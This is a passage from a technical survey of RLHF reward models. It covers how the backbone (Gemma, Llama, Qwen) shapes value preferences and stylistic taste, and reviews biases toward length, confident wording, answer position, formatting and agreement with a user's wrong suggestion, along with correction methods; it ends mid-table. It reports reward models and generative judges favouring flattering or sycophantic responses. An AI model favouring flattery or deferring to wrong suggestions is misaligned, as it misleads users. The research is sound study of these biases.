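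A second reward model, which the same developer built on Llama with the same preference data, ranked variants of "Freedom" first. This pair shows the most striking difference between backbones, but it is not typical. Both are Generalizable Reward Models, whose regulariser may preserve more of the backbone than ordinary training does.

Across the ten reward models, whether the backbone was Gemma or Llama explained 27% of the variance in how differently pairs of models ranked the tokens. Size may account for some of that, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the six Llama models has more than 8 billion.

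### Agency and communion

Two words, "Love" and "Freedom", are weak evidence of a pattern, especially one noticed after reading the results, so in 2026 Christian and colleagues tested the same ten reward models with word lists that psychologists had compiled for other purposes. One list covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends", "family").

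They also expanded the prompt into 54 versions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combines three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and three ways of requesting one word. For every reward model and prompt, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. This is evidence against the explanation that the models score some words highly whatever the question, perhaps because the words are common. That would push the ranks in the same direction for both kinds of prompt.

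The differences had effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart and the two groups overlapped heavily. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a random result from the group that favours a category will rank higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the backbone made no difference.

The preference is also relative, since even the Llama models had more communion words (about relationships) than agency words (about individual success) among their ten highest-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

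A second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. With positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. With negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, and the difference for fairness was not significant. A model that ranks authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing doesn't clearly value authority, so only the care result is good evidence of a difference in values.

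The effective sample is smaller than 54 prompts and ten reward models, because the prompts are close paraphrases of one another and eight of the models come from three developers. But each of those developers built on both backbone families, so differences between developers are unlikely to explain the split.

### The same gap in the backbones

If the reward models inherited this difference from their backbones, the backbones should show it too. Christian and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B the same 54 prompts and recorded the probability each assigned to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for negative prompts. The pretrained versions did too, so chat training alone can't be the source.

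They then looked for the largest differences between the two models without choosing any words in advance. The method comes from the mathematics of RLHF. Suppose a model gives an answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*), and a developer trains it on a reward *r*(*y*) with a KL penalty of weight β. In theory, the best possible result of that training is a model with the probabilities

*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

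where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*r*(*y*) = β × ln(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)) + β × ln *Z*

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula recovers the reward from the two models' probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt, even if neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as *p* and Llama as *q*, it gives the implicit reward that would train Gemma to answer like Llama.

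In practice, the plain ratio mostly finds junk. A language model gives a tiny probability to nearly every token, and the ratio of two tiny numbers can be enormous. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*)

The table shows the effect with made-up probabilities.

| Answer | *p* | *q* | ln(*q*/*p*) | Weighted score |
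|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| A stray code fragment | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.000000003 |

The unweighted ratio ranks the code fragment first, although neither model would ever produce it. After weighting, an answer can have a large score only if at least one of the models might give it.

To check that the weighted score detects real changes, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words, including "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original on held-out prompts. With a matching chat template, the ten words with the highest weighted scores were the ten they had trained the copy to use.

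For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "That" was second, though it is more likely to be the start of a sentence than an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. The asterisks that mark bold text scored lowest, at −0.51, and "Love" was second-lowest, at −0.39. So the values gap is among the largest differences between these models on this prompt, but differences in formatting and phrasing are about as large.

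"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1B to 70B) with a Gemma 2 model (2B to 27B), and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models' greater confidence could explain part of this growth. If a larger Gemma model puts nearly all of its probability on "Love", less is left for "Freedom", so the ratio of Llama's probability for "Freedom" to Gemma's rises even if both models still rank the two words in the same order as before.

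### How much preference data it takes to close the gap

The open reward models differ in more than their backbones, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. One Llama model and one Gemma model used Skywork's earlier mix of about 77,000 preference pairs. The others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection.

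During the Skywork runs, the models were saved every 1,000 steps and the token search was repeated on each checkpoint. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the first checkpoint. Over training, the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The gap narrowed for about a third of the run, then stayed open. At 16 pairs per step, it stopped narrowing after about 50,000 pairs, before the end of the first pass over the data, and the second pass did not narrow it further.

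The final gap was smaller in runs with more data, and the source of the data made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome the difference between Llama and Gemma. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a gap that stops shrinking after 50,000 pairs. New pairs may keep reducing the gap after repeated ones stop doing so, or the two datasets may differ more than they seem to. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, since the study doesn't measure how much the gap varies between repeated runs.

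An exploratory test with Qwen2.5 3B as the backbone suggests that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. The Qwen reward model favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between the Qwen and Llama models did not shrink during the Skywork run, may have grown, and was still present after 106,000 pairs. If the gap grew, the bias is not just a remnant of the backbone, and the preference data must have affected Qwen differently from the other two.

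In the other result, a striking gap remained between the Gemma and Llama versions of the Generalizable Reward Models after training on more than 630,000 pairs and then on the Skywork data. The regulariser is an obvious possible explanation, but Christian and colleagues did not train matching models without it, and they say that separating its effect would take more targeted experiments.

Their use of LoRA may also have preserved the backbone's values and tastes, because LoRA restricts how far the weights can move. Full fine-tuning on the same pairs might have closed the gap sooner.

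The controlled runs are good evidence that the backbone causes the difference, since nothing else varied between the two reward models. The evidence that the difference comes from pretraining is less direct. All the trained reward models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the link to pretraining depends on finding the same pattern in the pretrained models' word probabilities. Training reward models from the pretrained checkpoints would test that link better.

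### What one-word answers say about policies

One-word answers are unlike anything in normal preference data, and the top of a list can be close to noise. After the Skywork run, the Qwen reward model's highest-scoring answer was "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word from software licences. The Llama model's top five were "groot" (Dutch for "great"), "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma model's top five were "Possibility" and spellings of "Wonder" and "sonder". These lists don't show the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom", so the case for a remaining gap depends on the median ranks of many words.

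Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they can ask. They also tested few dimensions of value, trained only small reward models and studied few backbones. In partial defence of the method, they point out that their 2025 work saw similar patterns in high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens. However, they found those answers by using an optimisation technique to search for extreme scores, and a policy would not normally write them.

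They also write that the bias shows up in the behaviour of language models trained on these rewards, but they infer this from the highest-scoring tokens. They didn't train a policy or use the reward models for best-of-N sampling, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with a Gemma reward model gives noticeably more communal advice than one trained with a Llama reward model.

The effect on a policy depends on the size of the score gaps, which ranks don't show. In the Gemma list from 2025, "LOVE" scored 0.41 more than "HOPE". Malik and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05 in their PPO experiments. With that weight, under the RLHF formula above, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of "LOVE" over "HOPE" by exp(0.41/0.05), or more than 3,000. Real training stops far short of this, and in most conversations, such as one about a broken printer, the scores depend mainly on other things.

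The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model, so a Gemma policy trained with a Gemma reward model could get the same bias from both models. The closest evidence on policies that Christian and colleagues cite is *Inside you are many wolves*, by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which follows value trade-offs in language models through RLHF. It also reports that the choice of base model had a lasting effect, with gaps that narrowed during training but did not close.

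### Preference for the backbone's own writing

Gemma was likely to answer "Love", and a reward model built on Gemma gave that answer a high score. If this pattern holds in general, a reward model should also give higher scores to whole responses that resemble what its backbone would have written.

In the test with 977 prompts and eight generators, Malik and colleagues compared reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. The useful comparison is between reward models judging the same responses, because the eight generators differ in quality. A high rank for Qwen's responses under a Qwen reward model could reflect how good they are. If Qwen's responses had an average rank of 3.1 under Qwen reward models and 3.5 under the others, their quality couldn't explain the difference, because both groups judged the same text.

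Each group of reward models ranked text from its own backbone, or in Tulu's case from the same lineage, higher than the other groups did. The difference was small but statistically significant.

The Tulu result shows that post-training contributes to this taste. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same pretrained model, so if the taste came only from pretraining, reward models built on either should favour Tulu's writing equally. Those built on Tulu favoured it more. The gap in agency and communion, by contrast, already existed in the pretrained models.

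Malik and colleagues also split the results by preference data. Reward models trained on the Tulu 3 mix ranked Tulu's text higher than those trained on the Skywork mix did. This makes sense because the Tulu mix includes some of Tulu's own responses. Within each dataset, reward models still favoured their own backbone's text, so the backbone and the data have separate effects. Preference leakage from the teacher could have a third effect.

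If one language model wrote most of the responses in a benchmark, reward models built on that model would tend to favour those responses. This could unfairly raise or lower their scores, depending on whether the responses were the right or the wrong ones. Malik and colleagues drew the responses for RewardBench 2 from a wide pool of models partly for this reason.

### Style and the likelihood of a response

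Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured taste in a different way. Instead of recording who wrote each response, they calculated how typical it was of a particular language model. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, they started with the log probability that model *m* gives to the whole response and divided it by the response's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity over the other models in a panel of ten:

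style score = *s*ₘ(*x*, *y*) − median of *s*(*x*, *y*) over the other nine models

If Qwen assigns a response a log-probability of −0.50 per byte and the median of the other models is −0.60, Qwen's style score is +0.10, so the response is more typical of Qwen than of the rest. Subtracting the median removes whatever makes a text predictable for every model.

They calculated style scores for 4,800 responses, one chosen and one rejected for each of 2,400 prompts, and correlated these with the scores from five reward models. Three of the reward models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from Ai2 and one from OpenAssistant, which built it on DeBERTa, an older text model. A positive correlation means the reward tends to be higher for text typical of the model whose style is being scored. The table gives results for six of the ten styles, with uncertainties of 0.02 to 0.03.

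| Style | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
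| Llama 2 7B Chat | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Across all ten styles, each reward model's average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in ranks it accounts for, which is about 1% for a typical style and 14% for the strongest correlation, 0.37. The results held under several changes to the method, such as replacing the median with the mean or removing models from the panel.

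Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data. The result for Qwen2.5 7B doesn't fit this well. All five reward models favour its style, including the DeBERTa one from 2023, which can't have been trained on text from a model released in September 2024. Perhaps Qwen2.5 gives relatively high probability to clear, well-organised answers, and the reward models are responding to quality.

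Differences between prompts could also affect the correlations. Fein and colleagues pool responses to all 2,400 prompts, but Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts. If answers about mathematics are especially predictable to Qwen2.5, and a reward model happens to score all responses to mathematical prompts higher, a correlation will appear even if style doesn't affect which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. Ranking the responses within each prompt, as Malik and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

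### The backbone's share and the data's share

The Skywork models in the table show no preference for their own backbones' style. Rewards from the model built on Qwen3 8B have a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3 8B's style, slightly below the 0.08 for the model built on Llama. The smallest Skywork model gives lower rewards to text typical of its own backbone. This doesn't refute the small preference that Malik and colleagues found, which they measured with a better comparison. Their reward models trained on at most about 350,000 pairs, while the Skywork models trained on 26 million, enough to have removed much of what the backbones contributed.

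The reward models in this experiment also allow a rough comparison between the effects of backbone and data. For two reward models, take the difference between their correlations for each of the ten styles, ignore the sign and average the results:

| What differs between the two reward models | Pair | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone family | Skywork on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen3 8B | 0.05 |
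| Backbone size | Skywork on Qwen3 8B and on Qwen3 0.6B | 0.08 |
| Preference data and training recipe | Skywork and Ai2, both on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 |

Changing the data and recipe altered the reward model's taste almost twice as much as changing the backbone family did. This ordering is tentative because each row compares only one pair of reward models and some of the differences are within measurement error. It is consistent with the training runs on agency and communion, where the original gap generally shrank more with more preference data.

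With tens of thousands of pairs, the backbone will therefore probably influence the rewards. A developer with millions of pairs has more reason to worry about whose writing and judgements are in the data. In either case, the developer can use the token search as a quick check before training a policy. Scoring a few hundred value-laden words takes a few hundred short forward passes per model, and the developer can compare the rankings from two candidate backbones trained on the same pairs.

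## Length, confidence and other features that reward models score wrongly

A spurious feature changes a reward model's score without making the response better. Length is the best-known example, and others are confident wording, the position of an answer in a list, agreement with the user, and formatting. The backbone affects how strong these biases are, but the preference data often matters more. Developers can weaken the simpler biases, though most corrections also remove something useful.

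### How a mild imbalance becomes a strong preference

In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen 56 to 63% of the time, according to *A Long Way to Go*, as cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models trained on such data show a much stronger link between length and score.

This can happen even if every label is right. Suppose a teacher always prefers the more complete of two answers, and in 60 pairs out of 100 the more complete answer is also the longer one. The reward model can measure length exactly. On a difficult topic, though, it can pick out the more complete answer only 55% of the time. If those mistakes have nothing to do with length, the 100 pairs divide like this:

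| Model's reading of completeness | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 33 | 22 |
| Wrong | 27 | 18 |

In 49 pairs, the longer answer is not the one that seems more complete to the model. The teacher chose the longer answer in 27 of these and the other in 22, so training gives length more weight. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the longer answer gets a bonus of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, and the answer that seems more complete gets ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Because the length bonus is larger, the reward model ranks the longer answer first in all 100 pairs, although the teacher chose it in only 60.

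The model could not do better on this data, since following length is right 60% of the time and following its own estimate of quality is right only 55%. Errors arise when length no longer goes with completeness, as in padded responses. If the quality estimate were right 70% of the time, its bonus would be 0.85 and length would no longer decide the ranking. A backbone that estimates quality more accurately should therefore depend less on length.

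Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork's earlier mix and found imbalances in other features. When only one response in a pair contained a list, that response was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon the figure was 54.4%. Some of the imbalance may come from how the pairs were made. In one component of the mix, an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones, so almost any feature typical of a chat model's style would predict the label.

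### Five reward models and four biases

Fein and colleagues also tested the five reward models from their style study for other biases. Three of these are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training recipe but differ in backbone. Ai2's model has the same Llama 3.1 8B backbone as one of the three.

The length test used grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and one right and one wrong solution were kept. The same model then padded the right solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the right one is short or padded.

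The DeBERTa model picked the right solution 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing, and 83.7% when it was padded. It rewards length and can't judge the maths. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Ai2's model picked the right solution 81.2% of the time when it was short and 56.2% when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to data curation meant to remove the preference for long answers, and that curation seems to have gone too far.

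To test the effect of hedging, researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. A hedged right answer may reasonably score below a direct one, but it should still beat a wrong answer. Hedging the right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. On multiple-choice maths, the Skywork Llama model favoured the hedged version in only 0.7% of cases.

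A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so its position bias, unlike the order effect in teachers, concerns where the right option appears in the prompt. Fein and colleagues moved the right option between positions A and D and measured how much accuracy varied. For the four newer models, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 5.3 points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 7.6 to 17.2 points on maths.

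To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that the reward model got right, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The table shows how often each model switched to the suggested answer, along with the other results.

| Measure | Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | Skywork, Qwen3 8B | Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAssistant, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
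| Change in accuracy when the right answer is padded | −11.8 | −13.9 | −7.5 | −25.0 | +34.2 |
| Change in accuracy when the right answer is hedged | −30.6 | −23.1 | −27.1 | −22.6 | −9.4 |
| Variation with answer position, maths | 17.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 10.8 | 27.7 |
| Accepts the user's wrong answer, % | 43.1 | 23.7 | 30.8 | 58.3 | 63.3 |

The two 8B Skywork models, which differ only in backbone family, are 6.4 points apart on padding, 4.0 on hedging, 0.2 on position and 7.1 on sycophancy. Llama is less affected by padding, and Qwen by hedging and sycophancy. The two Llama models, which differ in data and recipe, are 17.5 points apart on padding and 27.5 on sycophancy. The data clearly matters more than the backbone family for padding and sycophancy, while the two matter about equally for hedging.

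Backbone size matters most for position and sycophancy. Moving from Qwen3 0.6B to 8B more than halves the variation with position and lowers the sycophancy rate by 19.4 points. This fits the example above, where a model that can't judge the answer relies more on other cues. But each comparison involves only one pair of reward models, and the sycophancy questions differ between models because each model is tested only on those it can answer. Sycophancy also varies greatly with the type of question. The Skywork Llama model accepted wrong suggestions on 51% of the maths questions but on only 12% of those from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

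In another test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence mainly when it had picked the right answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork Llama model and 0.18 for Qwen3 8B, so the backbone can affect how well a reward model matches confidence to correctness.

### Rewording and formatting

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the pairs in the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, while others are adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code. The paper tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, seven of them classifiers with a reward head and three generative. All ten lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on the adversarial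 changes.

RewardBench's maths pairs are flawed because the right solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format. The classifier that was best on the original pairs also lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

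Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. For a response *y* with rating *s* and paraphrase *y*′, the loss is

*L* = (score(*y*) − *s*)² + α × (score(*y*) − score(*y*′))², with α = 10

This cut the average drop in accuracy from 16.6 to 8.7 points on difficult chat pairs and from 20.7 to 15.8 on reasoning. It also helped with changes the model had not seen in training. However, accuracy on the original pairs fell by 1.7 to 5.7 points, depending on the category. On safety, this loss was larger than the reduction in the drop, so accuracy on the altered pairs also fell, from 75.3% to 73.1%.

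RM-Bench tests the effect of style more systematically. Each right and wrong response comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups. The right response has the richer style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong response has the richer style in Hard pairs. A reward model that ignores style should have about the same accuracy on all three.

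Wang and colleagues trained reward models from four backbones on Skywork's earlier mix, with five runs each.

| Backbone | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 67.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 |

Every model scores below 50% on Hard, which is worse than chance, when the wrong answer looks more polished. Model size makes almost no difference to the gap between Easy and Hard, which is 44.3 points for the 2B Gemma model and 43.4 for the 27B one. For Llama the gap is 39.6 points, a modest but probably real improvement.

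Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' preferences with people's, not with known right answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or with more jargon. To keep traces of the rewriting from affecting the result, they compared each altered response with a second rewrite that removed the feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

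The results are averages over four reward models trained on Skywork's earlier mix, so they don't show differences between backbones. The models' choices differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the reward models tended to choose responses with more of the feature (a correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose those with less (−0.12).

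Generative judges had similar problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### When a preference for length is legitimate

A longer answer can be better because it explains more, and people may also like a particular style. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, the lowest rate of the five features. Removing the preference for lists would have made these reward models worse at predicting what people want.

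Fein and colleagues answer this objection by holding correctness fixed. They allow a reward model to take length into account, but a right solution to a maths problem should still beat a wrong one after it has been padded. By this standard, the 25-point drop for Ai2's model is a fault even if readers find 477 words tiresome.

The standard does not determine how a short right answer should compare with a long one, and that comparison affects what a policy learns once most of its answers are right. It also applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked. An essay or a piece of advice has no checkable correctness to hold fixed, and making it longer often changes its content. Human judgements can fill some of the gap, but they also reflect people's own tastes. The preference pairs can't settle the matter either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that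 many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

### Correcting the data

The most thorough correction is to curate the preference pairs. With a Llama 3.1 8B backbone, the model trained on Skywork's earlier mix averaged 68.1 on RM-Bench, while the experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model, trained on the much larger curated dataset, scored 96.0. No change of backbone in the table above improves the score by nearly as much. But the curation took millions of pairs and about nine months of human annotation, and the released models still penalise padding and hedging and accept wrong suggestions.

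Adding pairs that target a known bias towards a feature takes fewer resources. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated pairs in which the rejected response was a version that exaggerated the feature, then fine-tuned the reward models on them. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench held up. However, the developer has to name each feature in advance, and most of the disagreement remained. Always labelling the exaggerated version as worse could also make the models undervalue features that people like.

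### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. For length, the procedure is:

1. Run padded and short right answers through the reward model and record the final hidden state *h* of each.
2. Subtract the average hidden state of the short answers from that of the padded ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that stands for verbosity.
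3. For each new response, remove the part of *h* that lies along *p*:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*p* · *h*)*p*

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along *p*, which is called null-space projection. Suppose *h* is (2, 1), *p* is (0.6, 0.8) and the reward head is (0.7, −0.2). The original score is 1.2. The component along *p* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the corrected state *h*′ is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the new score is 0.68.

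If the head is linear, the developer can make the same change once by replacing *w* with *w* − α(*w* · *p*)*p*. In the example, the new head is (0.544, −0.408), which scores the original *h* at 0.68. The correction then adds no computation when the model runs.

With the verbosity direction removed, Ai2's model picked the padded right answer over the wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and the Skywork Qwen3 8B model rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. The Skywork Llama model gained only 2.1 points, which was not significant. The DeBERTa model fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as it should, because it had been choosing by length alone. The accuracy penalty for hedging came within 4 points of zero in all five models.

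Removing the length or position directions lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.8 points, while removing the hedging direction did not change it. Less visibly, removal also weakened legitimate preferences. On maths questions that the Skywork Llama model answered correctly, it had always preferred the direct right answer to the hedged one, but afterwards it did so only 59.9% of the time.

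The gains in selecting responses were also limited. Fein and colleagues had each reward model choose among 64 solutions to each of 807 maths problems. Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of this gain came from the DeBERTa model. The other four models averaged 69.4% before and after. They had little length bias to correct, because their scores had almost no correlation with length among solutions to the same problem.

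The strength of the correction has to suit the backbone, because a setting tuned on one can damage a reward model built on another with the same data. For the confidence labels, full removal (α = 1) raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in the Skywork Qwen3 8B model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the Skywork Llama model.

### Why sycophancy resists this correction

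The ideal weight on agreement with the user depends on whether the reward model can answer the question itself. If it can't, the user's suggestion is useful evidence, but if it can, a wrong suggestion should not change its choice. Removing a direction, however, changes the weight by the same amount for every question.

Fein and colleagues tested this by removing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement. The table averages their results over four sets of questions. "Misled" means that the model switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one, and "helped" means that it switched from a wrong answer to the user's right one.

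| Reward model | Misled, before | Misled, after | Helped, before | Helped, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 46% | 35% | 47% | 26% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 24% | 39% | 27% |
| Ai2, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |

The correction removed more helpful agreement than harmful agreement from every model. For Ai2's model, it removed most of the helpful agreement and almost none of the harmful agreement.

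A better direction might separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states and measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For padded and short answers, the four newer models had AUCs of at least 0.996, and removing a single direction lowered them to between 0.51 and 0.77. For harmful and helpful agreement, the AUC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any removal. The hidden states for the two kinds of agreement are too similar to give a clean direction to remove. The study also found that sensitivity to model style is hard to correct with a simple linear fix.

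### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues keep the same preference pairs and change how much each one counts. The method, which they call patterning, starts from a trained reward model with a Gemma 2 9B backbone:

1. Sample many slightly altered copies of the trained weights, all of which still fit the training data well.
2. For each copy, record the loss on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard groups of RM-Bench.
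3. For each training pair, calculate its susceptibility, χ = −Cov(loss on the group, loss on the pair − average training loss). A positive value means that giving the pair more weight should raise the group's loss.
4. Choose a target change in the three losses. Wang and colleagues used (2, −1, −2), which raises the loss on Easy and lowers it on Normal and Hard.
5. Calculate the weight of each pair *j* from the formula below, and train a new reward model with those weights.

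weight*ⱼ* = 1 + α(χ⁺*d*)*ⱼ*

Here *d* is the target, α sets the strength, and χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, which gives the smallest weight changes that should produce the target. Suppose there are only three pairs, with susceptibilities of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 for the Hard loss, and the target is −1. The formula gives changes of −3.33, 1.67 and 1.67. With α = 0.15, the weights become 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25, so the pair that raises the Hard loss counts for less.

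In the real run, 5.3% of the weights were negative, and Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs. The calculation also showed that truncation had made the two responses identical in 2,504 of the original 77,012 pairs.

Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, to 56.6%, but fell by 14.0 points on Easy, 1.5 on Normal and 1.4 on RewardBench 2. The drop on Easy is not necessarily a fault, since some of the accuracy there had come from style. But style can't help on Normal, so the drop there shows that the new model is no better at judging content, even though it relies less on style.

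The averages combine very different results across domains. On chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, while on code it barely changed. On safety prompts that deserve an answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer beats a short refusal. The reweighting had treated these pairs as examples of length bias. Resetting their weights to 1 recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy in that domain.

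A more detailed target, with separate losses for five domains, avoided the collapse. It still raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, but RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

Without recalculation, the weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2B Gemma model and 13.6 for the 27B one, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The pairs that cause the bias therefore seem to depend partly on the backbone. This matters because the weights may need recalculating for a new backbone, and computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs. SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside the network without any training, raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on a different reward model. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent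 test.

### Changing neurons at inference time

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the activations of individual neurons throughout the network. They target five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words repeated from the prompt. On 500 RewardBench examples, they correlate every neuron's activation at the last token with the amount of each feature. They select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations, less than 2% of the total. When the model scores a response, they set each selected neuron's activation to its median.

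In causal terms, a response can affect the score directly through its content or indirectly through neurons that track style. Fixing those neurons at the same value for both responses blocks the indirect route. This works only if the selected neurons encode only style, and a correlation with style doesn't guarantee that.

The table compares this intervention with two simpler corrections on RM-Bench. The length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character. Local regression estimates how the score varies with length and subtracts the estimate. GRM (Generalizable Reward Model) is built on Gemma 2 2B, and FsfairX is an older reward model built on Llama 3.

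| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
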